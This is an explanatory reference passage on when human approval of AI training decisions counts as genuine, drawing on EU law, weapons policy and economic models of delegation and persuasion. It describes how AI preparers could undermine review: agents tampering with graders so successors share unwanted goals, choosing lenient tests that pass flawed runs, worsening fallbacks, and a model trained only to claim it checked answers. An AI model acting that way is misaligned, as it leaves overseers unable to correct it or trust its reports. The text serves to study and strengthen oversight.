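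The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Article 14 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for recruitment, credit scoring or policing, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, their possible tendency to over-rely on the output, particularly when a system makes recommendations for people to decide on. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

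Awareness of a bias is a modest requirement and may not reduce the bias much. These duties also do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Whether any of this reaches a training decision

None of these rules requires a person to make, or even to approve, a decision about how an AI company trains a model.

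Article 22 of the GDPR and its British counterpart protect individuals from automated decisions about them. The choice of a grader or a data mixture may eventually affect millions of people, but it is not a decision about any one of them, so the SCHUFA reasoning applies only by analogy. Other parts of the GDPR do apply when training data contain personal information, but they govern whether the company may use the data, regardless of whether a person or an AI system selected them.

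Article 14 of the AI Act also does not cover training, but for a different reason. An AI agent that proposes reinforcement learning tasks or drafts a case for a training run is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts research, testing and development of AI systems and models before they go on the market, when most training decisions are made. Separately, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained the model, including the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model is designed to optimise. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A regulator can ask for the training documentation, but it would be complete even if an AI system had chosen the objective and written the reasons, because the Act does not require developers to record who made the decisions.

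In weapons policy, the final report of September 2026 is not binding, concerns only weapons, and no longer refers to design and development. The American directive comes closer because it requires human approval of a development decision. For certain autonomous weapons, senior Pentagon officials in named offices must approve the project before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it, and they can refuse at either point. The directive applies to the Pentagon's own weapons programmes, and none of these rules places an equivalent obligation on a company training a general-purpose model for the commercial market.

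## When a human approval of a training decision is genuine

Because no law requires a person to approve a training decision, no court has had to say when such an approval is genuine. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, found from public sources that senior people such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees nonetheless still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They add that formal authorisation "may not guarantee a human decision". Judging when it does requires adapting a standard written for weapons to a rather different kind of decision.

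### What carries over from weapons

An officer confirming a target and a head of research approving a training run are in similar positions. Both have the formal right to refuse. Both usually see one option that a machine has selected from many, and a mistake by either may harm people who had no say.

However, a missile has a target and a moment of impact, which is why Roff and Moyes could demand human control over each attack. The flawed grader in the invented example would do most of its damage months later, across millions of answers, each slightly less trustworthy than it looks. No single answer corresponds to the attack, and users who notice the problem may never connect it with the grader. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that flaws which reach a trained model are costly to repair, because the company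 has to train it again, and may never be detected. The approval is therefore one of the last chances to correct the grader without having to retrain the model.

The officer can also ask whether an attack is lawful, and long-established rules and cases help answer that. A reviewer has only the company's stated aims, its safety policy and the interests of the people the model will affect to go on. These can conflict, and there is no agreed way to rank them.

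Unlike a targeting computer, an AI system that proposes a grader helps to shape a model that may replace it and prepare later proposals. Pistillo and colleagues describe the risk of a "misalignment cycle", in which agents with unwanted goals tamper with training data or graders so that their successors share those goals. They do not claim that this has happened. If the model trained with the flawed grader helped to prepare the next run, a milder version of the cycle could start without any agent having goals of its own.

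A reviewer of a training run usually has more time than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had about a minute to decide. A run that will last three weeks can usually wait three days, and the company can discard the resulting model before anyone outside uses it. The pressure to hurry comes from competitors and the cost of idle chips, which justify haste less than an incoming missile does. A standard for training decisions can therefore reasonably be stricter than one for air defence.

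### Five conditions

The following five conditions for genuine approval were combined for this reference. Each has a basis in published work on oversight and control, but no source states them together.

- Authority: a refusal takes effect and costs the reviewer nothing improper.
- Information: the reviewer has some relevant evidence that the preparer did not choose.
- Understanding: the reviewer knows what the proposal would do, why it should work and how it could fail.
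- Time: the reviewer can examine the evidence and act on it before the decision takes effect.
- Dependence: had the proposal been materially flawed, the answer would probably have differed.

They are most similar to the account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), according to which people oversee a system effectively if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention on the task. People also need fitting intentions because someone with power, knowledge and attention may still be unwilling to make the effort.

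Authority here means the power to affect an outcome, which a formal right to decide does not guarantee. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. They give the example of a manager who has the final word on hiring but only signs off on an AI system's recommendations. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, add that a human's choice has to affect the outcome. A doctor has no effective authority if a diagnostic program overrules their corrections.

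The words "nothing improper" are there because every refusal has some proper consequences. The reviewer has to explain it, the project is delayed, and the refusal may turn out to be wrong. Losing a bonus tied to the launch date, or a place on the committee, would be improper. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers explain their work to an independent examiner, and they insist that a failed audit should not lead to disciplinary action or a worse performance review. Reviewers need similar protection, because people who are punished for admitting that they do not understand a proposal will learn to sign it anyway.

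Epistemic access has two parts, information and understanding. A reviewer can have one without the other, as when an expert receives only the summary or a novice receives every transcript. The preparer should not choose all the evidence because, as Pistillo and colleagues observe, people at these companies examine only a small subset of what agents do, usually after other agents have filtered it. If the preparer has missed a flaw, the evidence it selects will probably not show it either, even if the preparer is honest. The condition requires only some independent evidence because nobody can collect all of it again. In the grader example, twenty randomly chosen transcripts would have been enough.

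Bodkin and colleagues call approving AI-written work without comprehending it "meaningless". They expect approvers to have a thorough grasp of the design, the implementation and the process, good familiarity with the findings, and no more insight into the model's internal workings than the field has. Nobody can say in advance exactly what a training run will do to billions of parameters, so if approvers had to know this, no approval could be genuine. They also ask whether people had this understanding when they approved the work, so studying the grader after a complaint does not count.

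Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat having enough time as part of a person's ability to control a system. An automated car that warns its driver at the last instant leaves the driver with full authority but almost no chance to use it. Liu and Xu likewise describe meaningful control as the capacity to make informed choices within an adequate period. For a training decision, the period must be long enough for the checks the proposal needs, which may take an hour for a small data filter and two weeks for a new kind of grader.

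The five conditions do not list self-control and fitting intentions separately because the dependence condition covers them. A reviewer who is distracted, or who wants the run to go ahead whatever the evidence, would give the same answer to a flawed proposal as to a sound one, and so would fail the dependence condition.

### Why one signature cannot show dependence

Dependence comes from the tracking condition. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A reviewer's answers should likewise depend on the merits of the proposals, but the head of research's answer depended only on the numbers in the summary.

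Whether an approval is genuine depends on how the approver would have answered a different proposal. No document records that answer. Her signature shows only how she answered the proposal she was given. Her approval could mean that the proposal was sound or that she would have approved anything, just as a silent smoke alarm could mean that there is no fire or that the battery is missing.

The imagined case should be a flawed proposal presented as this preparer would have presented it, possibly with a summary that omits the flaw. If the proposal came with an honest warning, any reviewer would refuse it and the condition would be trivial. A flaw is *material* if it would lead a well-informed person with the company's declared aims and legal duties to refuse or change the proposal. For example, rewarding a model for checks it only pretended to make is material, but a spelling mistake in the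 grader's criteria is not. Dependence also varies with the kind of flaw. If a reviewer always notices an overspent budget but never notices a bad grader, the approval is genuine about cost but not about the training objective.

A little arithmetic shows how much a signature can be worth. Let $a_s$ be the probability that a reviewer approves a sound proposal and $a_f$ the probability that the same reviewer approves a flawed one. Bayes' rule gives

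$$\frac{P(\text{flawed}\mid\text{approved})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{approved})}=\frac{a_f}{a_s}\times\frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})}.$$

Suppose that one proposal in ten is flawed. A reviewer who approves 98% of sound proposals and 95% of flawed ones lowers the chance that an approved proposal is flawed from 10% to 9.7%. A second reviewer, who approves 95% of sound proposals and 20% of flawed ones, lowers it to 2.3%. The *detection rate*, the share of flawed proposals that a reviewer stops, is 5% for the first reviewer and 80% for the second, but their signatures look identical. If a reviewer approves flawed and sound proposals at the same rate, the signature carries no information about whether the proposal is flawed.

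Estimating $a_f$ requires many proposals, including some known to be flawed. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and reporting the share that people override. They concede that such tests plausibly overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. They found no published test of this kind on the people who work behind the companies' AI monitors.

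*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes two indirect measures. The first is a count of the defects found in AI-generated work after review, grouped by how much review the work received. This bears on dependence, although it misses defects nobody finds. The second is a short survey attached to decisions such as training-run sign-offs. It would ask whether AI systems generated the options, drafted the memo, or made a recommendation that people adopted without significant changes. The answers would show how often people follow AI systems, but not whether they would also have followed a bad recommendation. Chan and colleagues also note that researchers may have reputational reasons to understate the AI's part.

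### Human in the loop, accountability, consent and veto

"Human in the loop" means only that a person takes part somewhere, but people often use it and other terms as if they meant genuine approval. *What Makes Creation Human* (2026), which is about authorship of AI-generated work, treats meaningful control as a more demanding test than causal participation, and the same holds for training decisions. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a technical report on an AI model of that name, examines 769 task records from 56 people involved in developing the model. Agents frequently proposed the methods and carried out the revisions, while people made most of the final decisions. The records are good evidence of who made the final decisions, but they don't show how many of those decisions would have changed if the agents had proposed something worse. Bodkin and colleagues make a similar complaint about the automation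 level called "leads", whose definition "does not require understanding".

Holding someone accountable for a bad result requires being able to trace the result back to a person. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the backward link and distinguish it from a forward link, the person's awareness of their responsibility at the time of the decision. A log with the head of research's name on it fully provides the backward link, because the company would know whom to question after three weeks of bad training. The prospect of those questions might have made her more careful, but the log would not have stopped the run.

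Informed consent resembles a reviewer's approval more closely, because it also requires information, understanding and freedom to refuse, but it has a different purpose. A patient who agrees to an operation exercises a right over her own body. Her consent is valid even if she would have agreed to almost anything this surgeon recommended, and she need not check the surgeon's technique. A reviewer decides on behalf of others, most of whom will never hear of the decision. Trusting the expert, which is a good enough basis for the patient's consent, is a poor way to review because part of the reviewer's job is to catch the preparer's mistakes.

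A bare veto gives someone the right to stop a training run but no duty to examine it, so it meets the authority condition and possibly none of the others. Under OpenAI's guidelines, those who can veto a run should also review the safety case.

### Hard cases

Changing a few details of the grader example tests the conditions. Suppose first that the head of research draws twenty random transcripts before every approval, and that the agents' proposals have always been sound. She has approved all one hundred of them. Her approvals are genuine because she would have found the false reports in the flawed grader's transcripts, and genuine approval does not require disagreement. To an outsider, though, they look like rubber-stamping, and they could easily count as such under a test like the one in the SCHUFA ruling, which depends on how closely the outcome follows the machine's output.

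Her record is weak evidence for or against the value of her checks. If 1% of proposals are flawed, there is a 37% chance that a hundred of them include no flawed one, so a colleague who never looks could easily have the same record. The record doesn't show that her checks are useful either, because reading the transcripts would add nothing to safety if the agents never made a mistake. But nobody can know that the next proposal is free of mistakes without checking it.

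Now suppose that she signs without reading, the grader happens to be sound, and the model improves. Her approval was still not genuine, because she would have signed just as readily for the flawed grader. The credit belongs to whoever made the agents reliable. A company that judged its reviewers by results would rate her highly until she approved a bad proposal. Whether an approval is genuine depends on how the reviewer decided, so a good outcome is not enough to establish it.

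Approval of a general policy is harder to judge. Suppose she approves a rule that lets agents replace graders on their own whenever a pilot raises the share of answers marked as verified. Over the next month, they replace thirty. She has not genuinely approved any of the thirty new graders, most of which she has never heard of, but she may have genuinely approved the rule. The five conditions then apply to the rule, and the question is whether she would have refused it if it had been materially flawed.

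This rule is materially flawed because it would allow the grader that rewards pretending to check. A reviewer who asked how a pilot could raise that share without improving the checking would probably see the problem. She could then require a comparison with the transcripts, human review of a random sample, a cap on the number of replacements and an expiry date. The rule needs an expiry date because the agents and tasks will change, and evidence that supported it in March may be out of date by June. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies list the actions that AI systems may take at each level of human approval, including none. Such a list would at least show which rules somebody has approved.

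Roff and Moyes would not accept this arrangement for weapons, because the law of war requires a judgement on each attack. No such law applies to training, and a person may control thirty graders better by examining one rule carefully than by hurriedly approving each grader.

In another version, the agents present a single grader at four o'clock, and the company has reserved the chips from six. Sharkey would reject this straight away, but two hours gives the approver a good chance of catching this flaw if she can draw the transcripts herself and knows what to look for. If comparing one transcript with its answer takes fifteen minutes, she can check eight. Since a quarter of the transcripts contain a false report, the chance of finding none is only 10% ($0.75^8$). If only one transcript in twenty contained a false report, she would miss the flaw 66% of the time ($0.95^8$).

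An approval can also be genuine when the reviewer has only one option to approve, as long as refusing it has an acceptable result, such as keeping the old grader for another week. A single option is a problem if refusing it leaves the chips idle and her colleagues blame her, or if the run starts automatically when she does not answer. Lacking a meaningful choice may also affect how she sees her own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone-crash experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than overseers who had one. These are reports of feelings and do not measure how well anyone checked, but a reviewer who feels that the outcome is not really hers has less reason to open the transcripts.

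Finally, a committee can approve a training decision when no member has opened a transcript. The head of research signs because she assumes that the head of safety has tested the grader. The head of safety signs because the chief scientist has presumably tested it, and the chief scientist signs because the other two have signed. Each of them trusts a competent colleague, which is normally sensible.

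Committee members don't each need to understand everything. Bodkin and colleagues accept that knowledge of a large project is divided, and require only that for each important aspect some responsible person can answer the questions. A committee can therefore approve genuinely even if no member could have done so alone, provided that someone really examined the grader and that this person's objection would stop the run. Three members who each had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw would find it 87.5% of the time between them, but if each relied on the others to look, they would have no chance of finding it, however able they were. A record of who examined what would be more informative than the three signatures.

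### From approval to control

Companies can truthfully say that people approve their large training runs, and it is tempting to conclude that people control them. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. A person with the right to refuse approved the training decision.
2. A person who approves a decision, and could have refused, has made that decision.
3. Whoever makes a training decision controls what comes of it.
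4. If that person is in control, humans are in control of AI development.

The opening premise is usually true of large training runs, but less clearly true of everything else. According to Pistillo and colleagues, it remains unclear which decisions companies commit to reserving for humans no matter how capable the agents become. Anthropic is considering a requirement for human approval of "certain decisions" but has not said which ones.

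The argument's most serious flaw is the step from approving to deciding. The head of research approved and could have refused, but the agents had settled the content of the decision, and she would have given the same answer whether the grader was good or bad. She had what economists call formal authority without real authority. Premise 2 is plausible only if "approves" means "genuinely approves", and her signature alone doesn't show that she genuinely approved.

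A partial defence of the original version is that the possibility of refusal makes whoever prepares the proposals more careful. A research team that expects hard questions will test its grader more thoroughly, and it may instruct its agents to do the same. But this works only if the team expects reviewers to refuse flawed proposals, so the reviewers need a decent detection rate or at least a reputation for one.

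Correcting premise 2 does not make premise 3 true. Someone can examine a grader properly, approve it for good reasons, and still get a model that behaves in ways nobody wanted, because training produces behaviour that the model's designers did not specify and cannot yet detect by inspecting its parameters. Controlling the result also requires testing the model during and after the training run, and being willing to stop the run or discard the model.

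Premise 4 shifts the subject from one person to everybody. An executive's genuine approval may serve the company well but give the public no influence. Even within a company, hundreds of properly made approvals can together set a direction that nobody chose.

Human control also doesn't require human approval, since a system can meet the tracking and tracing conditions even if nobody signs anything when it acts. Genuine approval is one way for people to exercise control, and it has the advantage that a particular person can answer for it.

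### Control as setting and getting goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers who warn about losing control of AI rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, humanity does not control the sunrise, which needs no action from anyone, and a lottery winner does not control the draw, because they won by chance. The definition does not require power over the AI system itself.

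They name four requirements for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and change goals. The loop of sensing, deciding and intervening must work. The system must have "requisite variety", which means enough capacity, including reaction time, to cope with whatever gets in the way. And the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole.

Much of this matches the five conditions. Sensing requires information, deciding requires understanding, intervening requires authority, and a shortage of time counts as a shortage of variety. The last requirement has no counterpart among the five, because they concern the reviewer and set no standard for the preparer's goals. A preparer with bad goals therefore weakens control as Chin and colleagues define it, even when an alert reviewer catches everything the preparer does.

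In the original grader example, the two accounts agree. The company wanted a model that checks its answers but got one that only claims to check them. It lost control of that goal without any AI system seizing control, which fits Chin and colleagues' argument that systems far below superintelligence can already cause such losses.

The two differ in the case of a company whose agents reliably prepare sound training runs while the head of research signs everything unread. If the agents are reliable because the company selected and tested them carefully, it achieves its goals by more than luck and is in control on this definition, although none of its approvals is genuine. That verdict seems right for safety, and the company could drop the signature without becoming less safe. But it is unsatisfactory for responsibility, because her signature suggests that she judged the runs when she did not.

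Chin and colleagues' definition leaves the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to whoever sets the goals and to the context, so a company could meet the definition by expecting less. Reliability, like dependence, is also hard to verify because a record of good runs does not show how the company would cope with a kind of flaw it has not met yet.

Their most useful point is that control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. After the flawed run, the head of research has lost control of the training objective, but the company still controls whether to release the model. It can discard the model, repair the grader and start again, provided its release tests compare what the model reports doing with what it actually did. If the tests check only the final answers, as the grader did, the company will probably lose control of the release decision too.

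## How the one who prepares a decision can come to make it

The head of research in the grader example had formal but not real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. It gives the examples of shareholders who have little control over their board and top executives who often rubber-stamp their own divisions' projects.

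Such a gap can arise without a lazy manager or a dishonest subordinate. Economists have built models in which much of the control passes to whoever prepared the decision, even though the person with the right to decide is rational and nobody lies.

### Too many proposals to understand

Aghion and Tirole imagine a boss choosing among several projects that look alike at first. At least one would be a disaster, so picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. By making an effort, the boss learns what every project is worth with probability $E$. A subordinate learns the same with probability $e$. If the boss knows, she picks the project that is best for her. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, and she accepts because on average it is worth more to her than no project. Her expected payoff is

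$$u = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her own favourite, $\alpha$ is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and $g(E)$ is the cost of her effort. If the two want much the same thing, $\alpha$ is close to 1. The subordinate has real authority in a fraction $(1-E)e$ of decisions, although the boss could overrule him every time.

Now put a reviewer in the boss's place and an AI preparer in the subordinate's. Assume that the preparer always knows the merits, so $e=1$, and that the reviewer's chance of learning them depends on the hours $t$ she spends on each proposal:

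$$E = 1-\exp(-t/2.5).$$

This formula is an assumption for the example and does not come from Aghion and Tirole. Under it, she needs two and a half hours on average to understand a proposal, and some take her much longer. She has 40 hours a week.

| | 10 proposals a week | 80 proposals a week |
|---|---|---|
| Hours for each | 4 | 0.5 |
| Her chance of learning the merits, $E$ | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Decisions she controls | 8 | 14.5 |
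| Decisions the preparer controls | 2 | 65.5 |
| The preparer's share | 20% | 82% |

The reviewer works equally hard in both weeks and understands more proposals in the busy one, but her share of control falls from four fifths to less than one fifth. To restore it, she would need 320 hours or seven equally skilled colleagues.

How much the company loses depends on $\alpha$. In the busy week, before subtracting anything for the reviewer's effort, the company gets 96% of the best possible value if $\alpha$ is 0.95, but only 59% if $\alpha$ is 0.5. So it may lose little by handing control to a preparer with nearly the right goals. But the reviewer can estimate $\alpha$ only from the proposals she has understood, which are now a small share of the total.

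A rational reviewer also checks less as the preparer improves. In the model, she increases her effort until its marginal cost equals the marginal benefit:

$$g'(E) = (1-\alpha e)B.$$

With $e=1$, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the benefit of checking to a tenth. Checking less is then sensible on average, but it leaves her badly placed to notice if a new version of the preparer is worse than the old one.

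*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this theory largely predates modern AI and does not include an AI model among the decision-makers. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted it to a principal who can give the final say to either a person or an AI system. In this model, a better AI makes the person work less. If $E$ is the probability that the AI finds the best project and the cost of effort is a simple quadratic, the person's effort is $1-E$ when the AI has the final say and $1-\beta E$ when the person has it, where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the AI's choice suits the person. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $E$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, effort drops from 0.5 to 0.1 under AI authority but only from 0.75 to 0.55 under human authority.

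This is an argument for leaving the formal right to decide with a person, since people investigate more carefully when they expect their findings to matter. Athey and colleagues even find cases in which an organisation does better with a less reliable AI, because the person then stays alert. But their assumptions don't fit training decisions perfectly. In their model, the AI serves the principal and the person has other interests, such as a truck driver who wants to go through a friend's town for lunch. When a person reviews training runs, the AI may be the one with other interests.

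Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in managers losing control, because a subordinate who expects to get his way investigates more. They conclude that the best organisations always overload their managers somewhat. Athey and colleagues note that an AI system has no significant effort costs beyond those of developing it, so this advantage probably shrinks when an AI system prepares the decision. A company that overloads its reviewers would then give up control for little additional investigation.

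Adding reviewers doesn't always strengthen oversight. When several partners share the gains from a project equally, each has less reason to carry out an investigation that benefits them all, and for ordinary cost functions the subordinate ends up with more control. Partners with conflicting interests may investigate harder because they can't rely on each other's recommendations. That is a reason for a committee that can veto training runs to include someone whose main duty is safety.

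The model also assumes that the boss learns either everything about every possible project or nothing. A reviewer may understand only part of a proposal. Even if she fully understands the proposed grader, she may know nothing of a better one that the agents discarded, so the 80% in the quiet week overstates her control.

In another respect, the model is too pessimistic. Its uninformed boss has no influence because she would prefer any of the serious projects to none. Aghion and Tirole add in a note that if one of those projects would harm her, she can refuse to sign until the subordinate rules it out with evidence she can verify. A reviewer can do the same without understanding the whole proposal, but the threat works only if she can accept the consequences of refusing.

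### When refusing is expensive

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies local votes on public spending. An official such as a school superintendent proposes a budget, and the voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback set by law applies, which may be last year's budget or nothing. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. A majority will accept any budget that is at least as good for them as the fallback, so a worse fallback lets the official pass a larger budget.

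Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. Voters with a crumbling bridge will approve a more expensive replacement than voters with a decent one, although standard cost-benefit analysis suggests that the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old. Requiring voters' approval for all spending can also strengthen the official who writes the proposals. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that if the fallback is zero spending, most voters may be worse off than if the official could levy some tax without asking them, though they admit this seems perverse.

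An idle computing cluster is a bad fallback. Let $x$ be the length of a proposed training run in days and $x^*$ the length that the reviewer would choose. Her loss from a run of the wrong length is $c(x-x^*)^2$, where $c$ sets how quickly the loss grows, and refusing costs her $F$. She accepts if her loss is no greater than $F$, so the longest run that she will accept is

$$x_{\max} = x^* + \sqrt{F/c}.$$

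Suppose she wants seven days of training with a new grader and then a pause for tests, and that $c$ is 10,000 dollars. The cluster has 10,000 chips at an assumed two dollars an hour each, or 480,000 dollars a day. If she refuses, the chips stand idle for three days while the agents prepare the seven-day run, so $F$ is 1.44 million dollars. The square root of $F/c$ is 12, so she will accept a run up to 12 days longer than she wants, or 19 days. Her limit would be ten days if another useful job were ready for the chips and refusing cost only 90,000 dollars, and seven days if refusing cost nothing.

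She has fully understood the proposal and made no mistake, and the preparer, which favours long runs, has told her nothing false. Her approval depends partly on the merits, since she would refuse 20 days. Still, 12 of the 19 days are there because the preparer made the only offer.

Unlike Romer and Rosenthal's voters, though, a head of research at most companies can cross out 19 and write 7. To do that, she has to know that a shorter run would work, and someone must be able to set it up before the chips fall idle. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

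Romer and Rosenthal also assume a single vote and complete certainty. Their *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) adds uncertain turnout and a sequence of votes. They also assume that the law sets the fallback and the official cannot change it, which favors the reviewer. AI agents that also schedule the cluster can unintentionally make the fallback worse. If they submit a run two hours before the chips become free and queue nothing else, rejecting the run could leave the chips idle.

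### A test that lets flawed runs through

A preparer can also influence a decision by choosing what the reviewer can find out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the results in full. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

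To apply this to training, suppose that 30% of proposed runs are sound. The reviewer approves a run if she thinks it at least 50% likely to be sound, and the preparer gains from every approval. Without a report, she would refuse every run, because 30% is below her threshold. If the preparer chose a test that always distinguished sound runs from flawed ones, she would approve the 30% that are sound.

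The preparer can do better with a less accurate test. Let the test return "go" for every sound run and for a fraction $q$ of the flawed ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{go})=\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7q}.$$

This is at least one half as long as $0.7q$ is no more than 0.3, which means that $q$ can be as high as $3/7$. At that value the share of runs that the reviewer approves is

$$0.3+0.7\times\frac{3}{7}=0.6.$$

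Out of 100 proposals, 30 are sound and 70 flawed. The test returns "go" for all 30 sound runs and for 30 flawed ones. The reviewer approves these 60 and refuses the other 40, all of which are flawed. Half of the runs she approves are flawed too. (At exactly 50% she is undecided, and the model assumes that she approves. A slightly lower $q$ would remove the tie.)

If she had refused all 100 without reading anything, she would have been right 70 times. With the report, she is right in 30 of her 60 approvals and all 40 of her refusals, which is also 70. The report changed 60 of her decisions without increasing the number she got right.

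Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove a more general version with an AI system as the adviser. The human makes a series of yes-or-no judgements and wants as many correct as possible, while the AI wants as many yeses as possible. If the questions are independent, the AI's best strategy leaves the human no better off than with no advice. If they are related, the advice may raise the human's score, but at most to halfway between the score without advice and a perfect score. For ten related runs, each 30% likely to be sound, the human would make at most 8.5 correct judgements, compared with seven if they refuse every run.

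The test can look reasonable and be summarized accurately. The pilot in the grader example was much like this, because a good grader would also have raised the share of answers marked as verified.

A stricter reviewer does much better. If she demands 90% confidence, $q$ cannot exceed $1/21$, so she approves a third of the runs and only a tenth of those are flawed. A threshold of 50% suits someone who minds approving a flawed run as much as refusing a sound one, but approving a flawed run is probably the worse mistake when the flaw may never come to light. The reviewer also benefits if the preparer misjudges how strict she is. A test designed for a threshold of 50% gets nothing approved by a reviewer who requires 60%. The economist Robertson finds something similar in the courtroom version, where persuasion fails if the prosecutor underestimates how much the judge dislikes losses.

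The model's strongest assumption is that the preparer commits to a test in advance and reports the result truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption for settings such as drug trials, where researchers must register the design before they gather data. They also show that a preparer can never gain more without this commitment than with it, so 60% is an upper limit.

The ceiling holds only if the reviewer knows how the test works. If she believes that $q$ is one tenth, she will take "go" to mean an 81% chance that the run is sound, when the actual chance is 50%. She would keep approving even if the test passed every run. Real proposals also vary in more ways than being sound or flawed. In a LessWrong forum discussion also called *Bayesian persuasion*, a contributor doubts that anyone could list the possible states of the world in most practical cases. Both complications leave the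 reviewer worse off than in the calculation.

### Interests and trained tendencies

The prosecutor wants convictions, but an AI preparer may not want anything. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no ambition and no interest in gathering authority, which makes it a perfect instrument for whoever sets its objective, its permitted actions and the data it relies on. On this view, real authority moves to the people who configure the agents. At an AI company, those people may be the research team that wants its run to go ahead. In that case, the team's ordinary human interests are enough to make all three models apply.

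This is partly right, but training can also give a model tendencies that nobody configured, such as reward hacking. A tendency is enough in Aghion and Tirole's model, which only requires the preparer's preferred proposals to differ from the reviewer's. In the cluster example, the preparer only has to favour long runs, and agents rewarded in training for higher benchmark scores might well do so.

The persuasion result could come about in the same way. Suppose a developer trained a preparer with a reward of 1 for each proposal the reviewer approved and 0 for each she refused. The average reward would be the share approved, and training would push the preparer towards the $3/7$ rule even if no person or machine had planned it. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) also argues that training existing models on people's preferences between answers, as many developers do, rewards text that makes users believe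 the model has followed their instructions. The paper's comparison with persuasion is an interpretation, though, and doesn't show that AI preparers choose lenient tests for training runs.

A model's trained tendencies can be hard to change. Park gave OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama 20 business decisions with two options each. One version of Llama had alignment training, which fine-tunes a model towards values such as honesty and avoiding harm. It was much less able than the other version to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change. The commercial models were at least about as rigid. In a separate ranking task, alignment training changed whose interests the model favoured.

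Park is concerned about organisations that buy a model and cannot alter these leanings. A frontier developer can retrain its own model, but it has to notice the leaning first, and it may not notice if it relies on the same model to prepare the evidence.

### Independent evidence and competing preparers

Whether the preparer has interests matters most once the reviewer starts checking for herself. An adviser with interests adapts to her checks, while a model's fixed tendency stays the same until someone retrains the model. Suppose the reviewer in the persuasion example can choose to run her own test, perhaps on a random draw of transcripts, which catches 80% of flawed runs and never flags a sound one. The results for 100 proposals are as follows.

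| | Runs approved | Flawed runs among them | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparer's report only | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Her own test as well, preparer keeps the 3/7 rule | 36 | 6 | 94 |
| Her own test as well, preparer recommends every run | 44 | 14 | 86 |

A preparer that seeks approvals gets the most by recommending every run, because the decision-maker's own test now removes enough flawed runs for her to approve the rest. The preparer's report is then worthless, but her test alone lets her make 16 more correct decisions than before. She does even better with a preparer that has a fixed tendency, because the two tests catch different flaws. Training that preparer on her approvals would turn its fixed tendency into an adaptive one, so a developer has good reason not to use those approvals as a reward.

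Her test has to be easy enough to use. After a "go" under the $3/7$ rule, it raises her chance of being right about that run from 50% to 90%. If she had to wait two weeks for it or ask the research team for permission, she might reasonably skip it, and the preparer's choice of test would again determine the decision. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) therefore lists the ability to request further checks as one of the conditions for substantive approval.

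A company could also have a second AI system argue against each run. If one system gains from approvals and the other from refusals, then whenever the reviewer is unsure, one of them benefits from giving her more evidence. Of the 60 runs marked "go", 30 are sound. If the critic proves that one of them is sound, the remaining 59 include 29 sound runs, just under half, and the reviewer refuses them all. The advocate can get some of those runs approved by identifying more of the sound ones, the critic can respond in the same way, and they can stop only when the reviewer knows which runs are sound.

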